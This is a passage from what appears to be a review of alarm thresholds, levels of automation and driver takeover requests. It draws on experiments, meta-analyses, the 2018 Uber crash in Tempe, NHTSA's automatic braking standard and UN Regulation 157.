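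Schuler reports a strong effect (p < 0.001) on how many people accepted nearly every silence without checking. In the last quarter, 10 people did so in the frequency group, 5 in the percentage group and 4 in the uninformed group. But the published test statistic matches a calculation that counts each person four times, once per quarter, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. For the last quarter alone, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.12.

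Feedback after every trial probably helped the uninformed participants catch up. An operator who rarely finds out whether an alarm was true would have to rely on the stated figures for much longer, so the figures might matter more at work than in the laboratory.

A system can also report how well it is likely to perform a particular task. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), people supervised a robot as it moved through a grid and could leave the robot under automatic control. Fewer tasks failed when the robot gave informed reports of its proficiency than when it gave none, and how people shared control with it varied with those reports. Such a report can warn a person before the task begins, whereas a graded alarm appears only once there is evidence of a problem.

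### When a single instruction is better

The most obvious risk of a middle grade is that people ignore it. In the two-grade version, half of the faulty containers got a yellow light, but students who couldn't check answered only a quarter to a third of yellow lights. That was sensible when both errors lost the same number of points. But at a PPV of 29%, ignoring the light is a mistake if a miss is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm, and designers usually choose a low threshold because they consider a miss much worse than that. When participants could check, they did so for 92% of yellow lights. A middle grade is therefore most useful where people have a quick check and the time to use it.

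Manufacturers still have a reason to keep the middle grade. If they raise a single threshold instead, they may be blamed when the alarm misses a danger. A yellow light formally counts as a warning, so the blame is more likely to fall on the operator who ignored it.

The grades can also convey the wrong probabilities. If only 1% of containers were faulty instead of 30%, the same detector with the same thresholds would have a PPV of 14% for red lights and just under 1% for yellow ones. Six out of seven red lights would be false, and operators who had learned to trust them in a simulator where faults were common would trust them far too much. Dangers in real workplaces are usually rare, so a designer must set the grades using the real base rate and revise them when it changes. An overconfident model causes a similar problem by putting doubtful cases into the highest or lowest grade.

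An operator with only seconds to act may need one clear instruction. If the designer knows how serious each kind of error is and the operator has no other evidence, the cost rule gives one best response to each grade, either to act or to do nothing. Using several grades then leaves the operator to make a decision that the designer could have made in advance. Several grades are worth the extra complexity when the operator can add information, for example by looking at the patient or knowing that a miss would be unusually serious tonight.

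Another difficulty with confidence displays in AI systems is that people may make less effort when the displayed confidence is high, as Agarwal and Moehring's participants did. That saves time only if high-confidence predictions are nearly always right. Dreyfuss and Hoong propose sorting an AI model's predictions into categories, which work like the grades of a likelihood alarm, with thresholds that allow for people's biases. The thresholds would also need to allow for lost effort, because people will stop checking predictions in a category they trust completely.

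## How the stage and level of automation change the costs

A graded alarm changes its signal as the evidence of danger grows, but a person still has to act on it. Some systems can also act on their own. A modern car may mark the vehicle ahead on a display, sound a warning if the gap closes too fast, and finally brake by itself. The same radar reading can lead to all three responses. A mistaken mark on a display does almost no harm, but a mistaken emergency stop can cause a crash, so the best threshold depends on which response it triggers.

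### Ten levels and four stages

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, listed ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. The usual modern wording is roughly this:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
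| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without involving the person |

The list covers decisions and actions, but not gathering and interpreting evidence. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided the whole task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation.

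| Stage | In a car that avoids collisions |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | Radar and cameras find the vehicles ahead, and a display marks them |
| Analysing information | Software predicts a collision from the distance and closing speed, and a warning sounds |
| Choosing an action | Software selects hard braking, or tells the driver to brake |
| Carrying out the action | The car applies the brakes |

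A collision warning automates the first two stages and leaves the other two to the driver, while automatic emergency braking automates all four, but only for a second or two.

Researchers combine stage and level into a "degree of automation", which rises with either. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) give the example of an alarm that identifies a specific critical situation. It has a higher degree of automation than a simple master alarm, but a lower one than a system that also advises on the response. The scale only ranks systems, and it can't compare one that does more at an early stage with one that does more at a late stage.

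### What each error costs

A false warning briefly distracts a driver and may weaken the response to the next warning. A false emergency stop can cause a rear-end crash. The benefits also grow as the level of automation rises. A mark on a display helps only a driver who looks at it, but automatic braking works even if the driver is asleep.

The cost formula compares an alarm with silence. When a system has several responses, the designer should compare each one with the next milder one, so only the extra cost and the extra benefit matter:

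step up if P > extra cost / (extra cost + extra benefit)

Here P is the probability of a collision. The extra cost arises on safe occasions, and the extra benefit arises on dangerous ones. The figures in the table are invented, and their unit is the cost of one needless glance at the display.

| Response | Cost if there is no danger | Harm prevented if there is | Probability at which to step up |
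|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the vehicle on the display | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Sound a warning | 20 | 2,000 | 1.3% |
| Brake hard | 2,000 | 6,000 | 33% |

With these figures, the car should inform the driver at a very low probability, warn at a somewhat higher one, and brake only when a collision is a serious possibility. Other figures would give other thresholds, but their order stays the same as long as each step adds more cost per unit of benefit than the one before. If the car used a single threshold for all three responses, it would either brake far too often or warn far too late. Separate thresholds also give the driver a chance to avoid the next step, because slowing down at the warning may keep the probability from reaching 33%.

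The level of automation matters because it determines what happens when nobody answers. At level 5 the system needs approval, so an inattentive operator turns a correct proposal into a miss. At level 6 it acts unless somebody objects, so an inattentive operator lets a wrong proposal go ahead. Suppose operators fail to answer a share u of proposals at either level and judge the others correctly. If PPV is the share of proposals that are right, the expected cost of each proposal is

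- with approval: u × PPV × C_M
- with a veto: u × (1 − PPV) × C_FA

The veto has a lower expected cost when PPV > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M), whatever the value of u. This is the same as the original cost rule. When nobody answers, the system should act if the action would be worth taking with nobody present, and otherwise wait.

These calculations treat the harm from a miss as fixed at each stage. In practice, it depends on how ready the person is to act when the automation doesn't. If people become less ready as automation does more, misses become more harmful. Experiments can test whether this happens.

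### More automation and harder failures

More automation should improve performance while it works and make matters worse when it fails. Human factors researchers call this prediction the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the main evidence for the effect, their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

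For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by results, treating results as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are opposite, and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
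|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Situation awareness means knowing what state a system is in and where it is heading. Some measures of it were indirect, such as whether people followed wrong advice. The first three results were statistically significant, although only narrowly for awareness, where five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

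The averages show how consistently the results point in one direction, but not how large the effects are. An experiment that compares two aids can score −1 whether the more automated one delays recovery by half a second or by a minute, so a designer who wants to add the harm of failures to C_M can't take a number from this table.

The harm seemed greatest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that compared aids on both sides of this boundary, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers suggest that people who choose the actions themselves stay aware of the situation, so they can recover more easily when the automation breaks down.

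The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks because, judging from the results listed for each experiment, only two of the six measured recovery from a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin. In one, a 2012 experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. One aid diagnosed faults, another also listed the necessary repairs, and a third carried out the repairs once the student had confirmed them. Students first had difficulty returning to manual control with the aid that carried out the repairs. The difficulty therefore began between choosing an action and carrying it out, one step later than the boundary in the meta-analysis.

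Wrong advice is closer to a false alarm than to a breakdown. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tailplane. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Compared with having no aid, pilots did better with either aid when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Wrong information hurt performance more when it came with a recommendation, and pilots often followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Pilots are therefore less of a safeguard against false alarms at the third stage than at the second.

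Automation that acts can also make people more careful. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which some participants had an aid that acted unless they vetoed it, and others had an aid that only made recommendations. The first group spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses and coped better with a total breakdown. However, the veto gave them a time limit that the others didn't have, so the cause isn't clear.

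### Do the results apply to experts?

Most participants in the meta-analysis were students with a few hours of training. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, according to Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. One of those four found better routine performance with more automation, two found no difference, and one found worse. The experiment with working air traffic controllers found no effect on any of the six outcomes. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the predictions may hold for simple tasks, but see little evidence for them in complex work.

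They also doubt that levels help designers. A 2013 report for the FAA found that several airlines had adopted rigid levels of cockpit automation but later dropped them, because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't fit on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

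Jamieson and Skraaning's article is a reply to David Kaber, who had reviewed the same problems and drawn a milder conclusion. By their account, Kaber agrees that individual experiments conflict and that research should move closer to real work, but he finds the levels of automation handy, wants finer-grained versions, and would not discard them without a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that people can reject a theory that predicts badly without having a better one. The disagreement matters less to a designer than it may seem, because neither side claims that a level number alone can predict how operators will perform in a particular control room.

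Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed nuclear operating crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale control room simulator, either manually or with one of three degrees of automation. Situation awareness was predicted to fall with more automation, but it rose, and neither workload nor the handling of failures changed as predicted.

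Wickens and colleagues raise five objections. Each condition had only eight crews, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. To measure awareness, the experimenters asked operators which readings were important, not what the readings were. They did not measure routine performance. With higher automation, the operators themselves reported more problems from being out of the loop, which fits the prediction. Finally, the failure was a valve in the plant that did not close, while the automated procedures kept working.

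The last objection is the most relevant to alarms. An automated aid that works correctly during a plant fault has not missed anything, so the experiment can't measure the harm its misses would cause. It does test whether operators can handle a plant fault while automation runs the procedure, an ability they need. Wickens and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the findings apply to real workplaces, which seems right given how few experiments have studied experts.

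### Newer tests with air traffic

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested the prediction with a much larger group, though again of students. In a simulated air traffic task, 102 participants had an aid that highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude and left them to decide whether to act. Another 102 had an aid that resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both aids handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and failed on the same six.

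Participants with the acting aid took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts the aid missed, but they did not miss significantly more of those conflicts themselves. They also intervened less often when there was no conflict and trusted their aid more.

The two aids differed in threshold as well as stage. The highlighting aid also marked 18 near misses that needed no action, so at most 57% of the pairs it marked were real conflicts, while the acting aid moved aircraft only when there was a real conflict. This fits the cost calculation, which gives a lower threshold for informing than for acting. Marking near misses also gave the highlighting group regular practice in judging pairs of aircraft, which could explain some of their speed.

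A related experiment used the same two kinds of aid with 192 participants, but the automation failed only once. This time the highlighting aid did worse, with the share of participants who missed the conflict 42 percentage points higher when it failed than when the acting aid failed. People had apparently stopped looking for conflicts among aircraft not highlighted. When only the acting aid failed, participants who had both aids noticed the problem 23.6 seconds sooner than those who had the acting aid alone.

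An aid at an early stage can therefore be unsafe even when a person makes the decision. If it seldom fails, people assume that nothing is wrong when it gives no alert, and a miss can go unnoticed at any stage. This is another reason to give a display a low threshold, since a few extra marks do little harm and people may overlook a danger that isn't marked.

### The one-second delay in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

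| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicted no conflict |
| 1.5 | Detected an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and began to withhold braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

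The operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been streaming a television show on a phone. The operator looked up about a second before the impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

Uber had built in the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. If the danger remained, the car braked up to those limits only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even when harder braking could have made the impact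 less severe.

The delay resembles the waiting time that hospitals add to monitor alarms, but here the car was moving at about 19 metres a second. Based on the recorded speeds, it was about 22 metres from the woman when the software detected the emergency. Stopping in that distance would have required average braking of about 0.85 g, more than the software allowed but less than the 0.92 g that police estimated the car could achieve on that road. By a rough calculation, the car would have hit her at about 30 mph if it had braked at once within the software's limits, or at about 22 mph with the faster build-up of braking that Uber allowed after the crash.

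The NTSB considered a brief suppression technically reasonable, since a system under development will make errors. It objected more strongly to a design that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable. By then a false alarm was much less likely and any reduction in speed would have lessened the harm, so little reason remained for a high threshold.

Uber also delayed the alert, although a needless sound does far less harm than a needless stop. The alert should therefore have had a lower threshold than the brakes and come first. Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have been too late for most drivers. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking within 3.5 seconds of the first detection, or no later than about two seconds before impact. At that point the software still predicted that the woman's path and the car's would not cross.

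A lower threshold could not have fixed that prediction. Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, which reduced its sensitivity in signal detection terms. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber later ran the recorded data through a newer version that kept the earlier positions. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said it would have identified her as a pedestrian and begun braking more than four seconds before the time of impact.

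Uber removed the delay after the crash and told investigators that false alarms had not increased. This is weak evidence that the delay had been unnecessary, because the company had made many other changes at the same time and was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and criticised Uber for rarely checking on its operators. The design had made their job unusually hard. The software did all the driving, on a route that Uber's test cars had covered about 50,000 times. It relied on the operator in the emergencies it would not handle, but gave no alert when it began to withhold the brakes. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, mainly because their radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo's simulations suggested that those systems might have prevented the crash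 or made it less severe.

### Automatic braking by law

Automatic emergency braking doesn't fit neatly into the usual levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning note that the best-known scale for cars, from the engineering body SAE, leaves it out, even though it takes control of the car's speed. In 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standard requiring it on new cars and light trucks, and projected that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. NHTSA also requires a forward-collision warning, so these vehicles must be able both to warn the driver and to brake on their own.

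The cars must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph, and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, according to Aftermarket News' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*. The speed matters for false alarms. To stop before a stationary obstacle, a car with speed v and deceleration a must start braking when the time to collision is

t = v / (2a)

To stop short of a stationary obstacle at 0.9 g, a car must start braking 0.6 seconds before impact at 25 mph and 1.6 seconds before impact at 62 mph. With 1.6 seconds left, the driver may still change lanes, or the obstacle may turn out to be beside the road. A rule that forbids any contact at high speed therefore forces the car to decide earlier, on weaker evidence. If a manufacturer can't improve the evidence, it has to lower the threshold for braking and accept more needless braking.

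The standard includes two false-activation tests to limit this. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover trenches in the road, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. The automatic system fails if it adds more than 0.25 g of braking. These tests cover two known causes of false braking, but they can't show how often a car will brake needlessly over years of ordinary driving. In effect, the standard sets a minimum hit rate in its test situations and leaves the false-alarm rate mostly up to the manufacturer.

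The rule's future is uncertain. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) amended some details and set a deadline of September 1, 2029, with another year for small manufacturers. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April 2026) that the lawsuit, further regulatory action and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure whether, when and in what form the rule would take effect.

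## Handoffs with a deadline: when a car asks the driver to take over

Automatic emergency braking takes control from the driver, whereas a self-steering car that reaches its limits has to hand control back. It alerts the driver to take over with a takeover request. At Level 3 on the SAE scale (conditional automation), the driver may watch a video until the request comes. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road throughout.

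A takeover request has a deadline, so its value depends on when it comes as well as on whether it is correct. The usual table of four outcomes leaves out timing, so it has no clear place for a late request.

| What the car does | What follows | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Asks in time | The driver takes over before the software reaches its limit | Hit |
| Asks too late | The software reaches its limit before the driver is in control | Miss |
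| Stays silent and fails (silent failure) | The driver has no warning | Miss |
| Asks when the software would have coped (unnecessary request) | The driver takes over for nothing | False alarm |

*Information & Signal Detection Theory*, a set of lecture slides by Hansman from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), counts a missed detection whenever the incident occurs despite the alerting system. For a handoff, this rule is better than checking only whether the alert sounded, which would score a late takeover request as a hit, because a driver who hears the alert half a second before a crash is hardly better off than one who hears nothing.

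Late requests and silent failures need different remedies. An earlier threshold can prevent a late request, but it can't help if the software has no evidence of danger. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 323 recordings in which a Level 2 car closed fast on a vehicle ahead before the driver took over. In 97 of them, the vehicle ahead was clearly visible on video but missing, delayed or inconsistent in the car's own data. The recordings don't show which component was at fault.

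### More time or better evidence

Jones (2007) calculates how much notice a driver needs in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, an MIT thesis on forward-collision warnings. If a car is travelling at 60 mph towards a stopped obstacle, the driver must start braking at 0.8 g at least 1.7 seconds before the car would hit it at that speed, or start swerving ten feet sideways at 0.5 g at least 1.1 seconds before. The warning must come earlier still to allow for the driver's response time.

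| Driver's response time | Notice needed to brake | Notice needed to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 3.2 s | 2.6 s |
| 3 s | 4.7 s | 4.1 s |
| 6 s | 7.7 s | 7.1 s |

(The thesis prints 7.2 seconds for the slowest braking response, but its formula gives 7.7.)

A warning early enough for the slowest driver must be based on weaker evidence, because sensors are less accurate at long range and other vehicles have more time to change course. Jones gives the example of a car in a bend that briefly points at an object beside the road. Simple software would predict a collision, although the car will be pointing elsewhere a second later.

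James Kuchar of MIT devised a way to plot this trade-off, the System Operating Characteristic curve. It looks like an ROC curve, but each point stands for a different alert time, and the axes describe how the encounter ends:

- P(unnecessary alert) = the probability that the driver would have avoided the hazard without the alert
- P(successful alert) = the probability that the driver avoids it with the alert

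An alert reduces the probability of a collision by the difference between the driver's chance of avoiding the hazard with the alert and without it. If 60% of drivers would have avoided the hazard anyway and 95% do so after an alert, the alert prevents a collision in 35% of cases. On the diagonal, where the two chances are equal, the alert makes no difference. Below the diagonal it causes crashes, for example by distracting the driver halfway through a manoeuvre. Very early alerts lie near the upper right corner, because nearly everyone avoids the hazard with or without them. Very late alerts lie towards the lower left, because drivers almost certainly need help but the alert comes too late to do much good.

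If an unnecessary alert costs C_UA and a collision C_M, the best alert time is where

slope of the curve = C_UA / C_M

Jones puts the best point where the slope is 1, which is right only if a collision and a needless alert are equally harmful. A collision does far more harm, so the best point is usually further to the right, where the curve is flatter and the alert comes earlier.

Because success depends on the driver's response and the car's brakes, a slow driver lowers the curve even if the sensor is perfect. Kuchar (1997), in *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles*, applied the method to a simplified rear-end collision and found that uncertainty about human response time was the main limit on performance, while the expected sensor errors had little effect. This finding concerns measurement errors and provides little evidence about software that fails to recognise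 an object at all, as happened in many of Wang and Zhou's recordings and in the Tempe crash.

Alerting the driver twice can ease the trade-off. In a simulator experiment, Jones found that drivers who got a mild early alert and then an urgent late one avoided hazards more often than drivers who got only the late alert. They also responded earlier and more consistently.

### Why the slow tail matters more than the mean

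Suppose a car at 100 km/h asks its driver to take over and stop for an obstacle. Braking at 0.8 g uses 1.8 seconds of the time budget, so the driver is late if taking over takes longer than the budget minus 1.8 seconds. Suppose also that two groups of drivers both take over in 2.72 seconds on average, a typical figure from simulator studies. Their takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. The first group has a dispersion (the standard deviation of the logarithm) of 0.49, the value in an example of driver response times on Hansman's slides. The second has a dispersion of 0.8.

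We also assume one unnecessary request for every true one at a time budget of 8 seconds, with the number of unnecessary requests doubling for every two seconds of extra notice. We count a late takeover as 50 times as bad as an unnecessary request. These last figures are invented. The table's numbers are all per 1,000 true requests.

| Time budget | Late, narrow spread | Late, wide spread | Unnecessary requests | Cost, narrow spread | Cost, wide spread |
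|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 129 | 173 | 500 | 6,940 | 9,140 |
| 8 s | 27 | 76 | 1,000 | 2,350 | 4,820 |
| 10 s | 6 | 38 | 2,000 | 2,310 | 3,880 |
| 12 s | 2 | 20 | 4,000 | 4,080 | 5,000 |

If a car gave drivers 4.5 seconds to take over, a driver with the average takeover time would just make it, but about 40% of the first group would be late. At 10 seconds, the second group has six times as many late takeovers as the first, although both groups have the same mean takeover time. Making everyone in the second group 10% faster would cut its late takeovers from 38 to 28. Narrowing its spread to match the first group's, without changing the mean, would cut them to 6. Designers therefore gain more by finding out who the very slow drivers are, and why they are slow, than by speeding up the typical driver.

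The table leaves out the cry-wolf effect, in which frequent false alarms make people slower to respond. With 10 seconds of warning, two in three requests are needless. This could further delay the slowest responses, which the extra time was meant to allow for.

### What lengthens a takeover

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They took longer when they were holding a phone or tablet or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect. The mean and standard deviation rose together, so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to delay the slowest takeovers even more.

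Takeover times also depend on how much time drivers think they have. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues describe, the means at the four commonest time budgets were:

| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left over |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.9 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 2.0 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.3 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 4.0 s |

Drivers used only some of the extra time. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, they took 19.8 seconds on average. They could surely have been quicker, and Zhang and colleagues want researchers to separate what drivers can do from what they feel they need to do. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time* (Sekadakis and Yannis, 2025) found a much weaker effect across 51 studies, with takeover time rising by only 1.8% per extra second of time budget. The four means above come from different experiments, and the studies with short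 budgets probably differed in other ways too.

The two meta-analyses contradict each other on urgency. In the newer one, urgent requests were associated with 37% longer takeover times, though the two may define urgency differently. Sekadakis and Yannis also link shorter takeover times to harder braking and swerving, and to moderately more crashes. Speed is therefore a doubtful measure of a good takeover, though the same emergencies may have caused both the faster takeovers and the crashes.

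*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found no takeover time that holds in general. Some of the mean times it lists, all for young drivers, show how much takeover time depends on the circumstances.

| Situation | Other task | Mean takeover time (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, light traffic | None | 2.58 s (0.97) |
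| Urgent, light traffic | Phone conversation | 2.76 s (0.88) |
| Urgent, dense traffic | None | 3.52 s (1.17) |
| Urgent, dense traffic | Phone conversation | 3.66 s (1.24) |
| Not urgent, light traffic | Reading | 3.61 s (1.79) |

In this sample, traffic slowed drivers far more than a conversation did. But Sekadakis and Yannis found that takeovers were about 11% shorter in heavy traffic. Perhaps drivers are more alert in heavy traffic but have more to check before they act.

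These studies time drivers up to their first deliberate input, which Liang and colleagues define as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. Drivers are often still in danger at that point. Wang and Zhou's recordings include 2,031 takeovers in which the car was closing on the one ahead. In 78.5% of them, the smallest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation disengaged than in the five seconds before. The median conflict took about two seconds to resolve.

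### How much time to spare

A time budget should therefore cover the takeover and leave something over. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) call the remainder the takeover buffer:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

A study at Delft University of Technology tested 57 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself at 100 km/h while the driver did a memory task, then asked the driver to take over 7 seconds before it would reach a crash scene in its lane. Each driver did this nine times, across three levels of traffic and three levels of task difficulty. In denser traffic, drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and felt more strongly that they had too little time. A harder memory task reduced the minimum time to collision, but drivers did not report needing more time, so they may be poor judges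 of how much a distraction has slowed them.

Safety and comfort were best with a buffer of about 5 to 6 seconds. But the time budget was always 7 seconds, so only drivers who took over within 1 to 2 seconds had that buffer. The spare time may have helped, or quick drivers may also be better drivers, and this result doesn't show which. As separate evidence, drivers reported how much more or less time they would have liked, and the buffer they preferred was fairly stable across traffic levels and tasks. But the experiment didn't test an adaptive budget.

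If the buffer is right, a driver who needs 2.7 seconds to take over should get about 8 or 9 seconds of warning, and one who needs 8 should get 13 or 14. The car has to predict how long its driver will need and detect the problem early enough to give that much warning. It can do that for a motorway exit on its map. If its sensors pick up an obstacle 7 seconds away, the car has to slow down to gain time, however well it predicts the driver's needs.

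A time budget can also be too long. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the budget grows and then get worse. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm because they see nothing wrong, and go back to what they were doing. Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, compared budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds in a simulator. They suggest longer budgets for harmless handoffs in complex surroundings and shorter ones for hazards in simple surroundings.

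### Predicting takeovers on real roads

Wang and Zhou tested how early an alarm could predict a takeover, using recordings of ordinary drivers. Every quarter of a second, their model estimated the chance that the automation was about to disengage, mainly from how fast the gap to the vehicle ahead was shrinking. They ran it on windows of up to three seconds that began when the car started closing on that vehicle. The automation disengaged in 308 of these windows and stayed on in another 1,268, which served as controls.

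| Target for false alarms | Control windows with a false alarm | Disengagements caught | Caught at least 1 s ahead | Median lead when caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29 (2.3%) | 102 (33%) | 61 (20%) | 1.00 s |
| 5% | 67 (5.3%) | 148 (48%) | 90 (29%) | 1.25 s |
| 10% | 147 (11.6%) | 178 (58%) | 118 (38%) | 1.25 s |

At the strictest setting, the alarm missed two thirds of the disengagements and gave a median of one second's warning before the rest. Fewer than 4% of the first group in the worked example would have taken over within a second. The hit and false-alarm rates correspond to a sensitivity (d') of about 1.4 to 1.6, which drops to about 1 if only warnings at least a second ahead count as hits.

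Wang and Zhou also report a setting with two false-alarm rates. The alarm sounded needlessly in 5.3% of quarter-second intervals, and 10.0% of whole windows contained at least one such interval. Each window had about nine intervals, so independent errors would have put a false alarm in nearly 40% of windows. The lower actual rate means that false alarms came in runs, with the alarm staying on through much of an affected window. A driver would take each run as a single false alarm, so the rate by window is closer to what drivers would experience.

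Neither figure is a rate per hour of driving, because the researchers chose the windows and made disengagements far more common than they are on the road. In the sample, 78% of the alarms at the 2% target were true. If one closing episode in 100 ended in a takeover, about 13% of the same detector's alarms would be true.

The signal to detect in this test was also the disengagement, and 209 of the 308 disengagements began with the driver braking. A missed disengagement may mean only that a cautious driver stepped in early. The test shows how hard it is to predict a takeover from the last few seconds of motion, but not how many crashes a takeover request would prevent.

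### The rules for automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157 governs systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. It originally allowed them up to 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand, and its timing depends on the reason:

- For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted road, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there if the driver never responds.
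- For an unplanned event, such as roadworks that the car did not know about, the demand must come as soon as the system detects it.
- For a failure of the system, the demand must come immediately.

The car must escalate the demand within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over 10 seconds after the demand began, the car may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing to a stop at no more than 4 m/s². It may start the manoeuvre at once if there is a severe failure. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or steer without waiting for the driver. Mercedes-Benz also gives its drivers 10 seconds, according to the Delft experiment.

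A slow response is therefore much less dangerous here, because the 10 seconds end with the car stopping itself rather than in a crash, as the 7 seconds in the simulator did. In the worked example, between 2 and 21 drivers in 1,000 would take longer than 10 seconds. The car would then begin to stop, which is far better than a collision but still a hazard on a fast road. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 160 to stop at 4 m/s², so it has to alert the driver to a planned event more than half a kilometre ahead.

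The regulation also addresses the drivers who are slowest to respond. The car must check that the driver is available, for example from eye movements, and warn a driver who seems not to be. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand. When a demand begins, the car must stop any film playing on its own screen. The regulation sets no numerical limit on unnecessary demands, so manufacturers decide how many to accept.

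### What simulators cannot show about rare requests

Almost all of the 129 studies in the 2019 meta-analysis used simulators. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* that this is useful because simulators can reproduce risky situations that researchers could not create on a real road. But takeover requests are common in simulator studies. In the Delft experiment, each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation took over, and drivers had practised for ten minutes and knew to respond promptly. Even when Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) wanted drowsy drivers for *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, they used only 20 minutes of monotonous driving.

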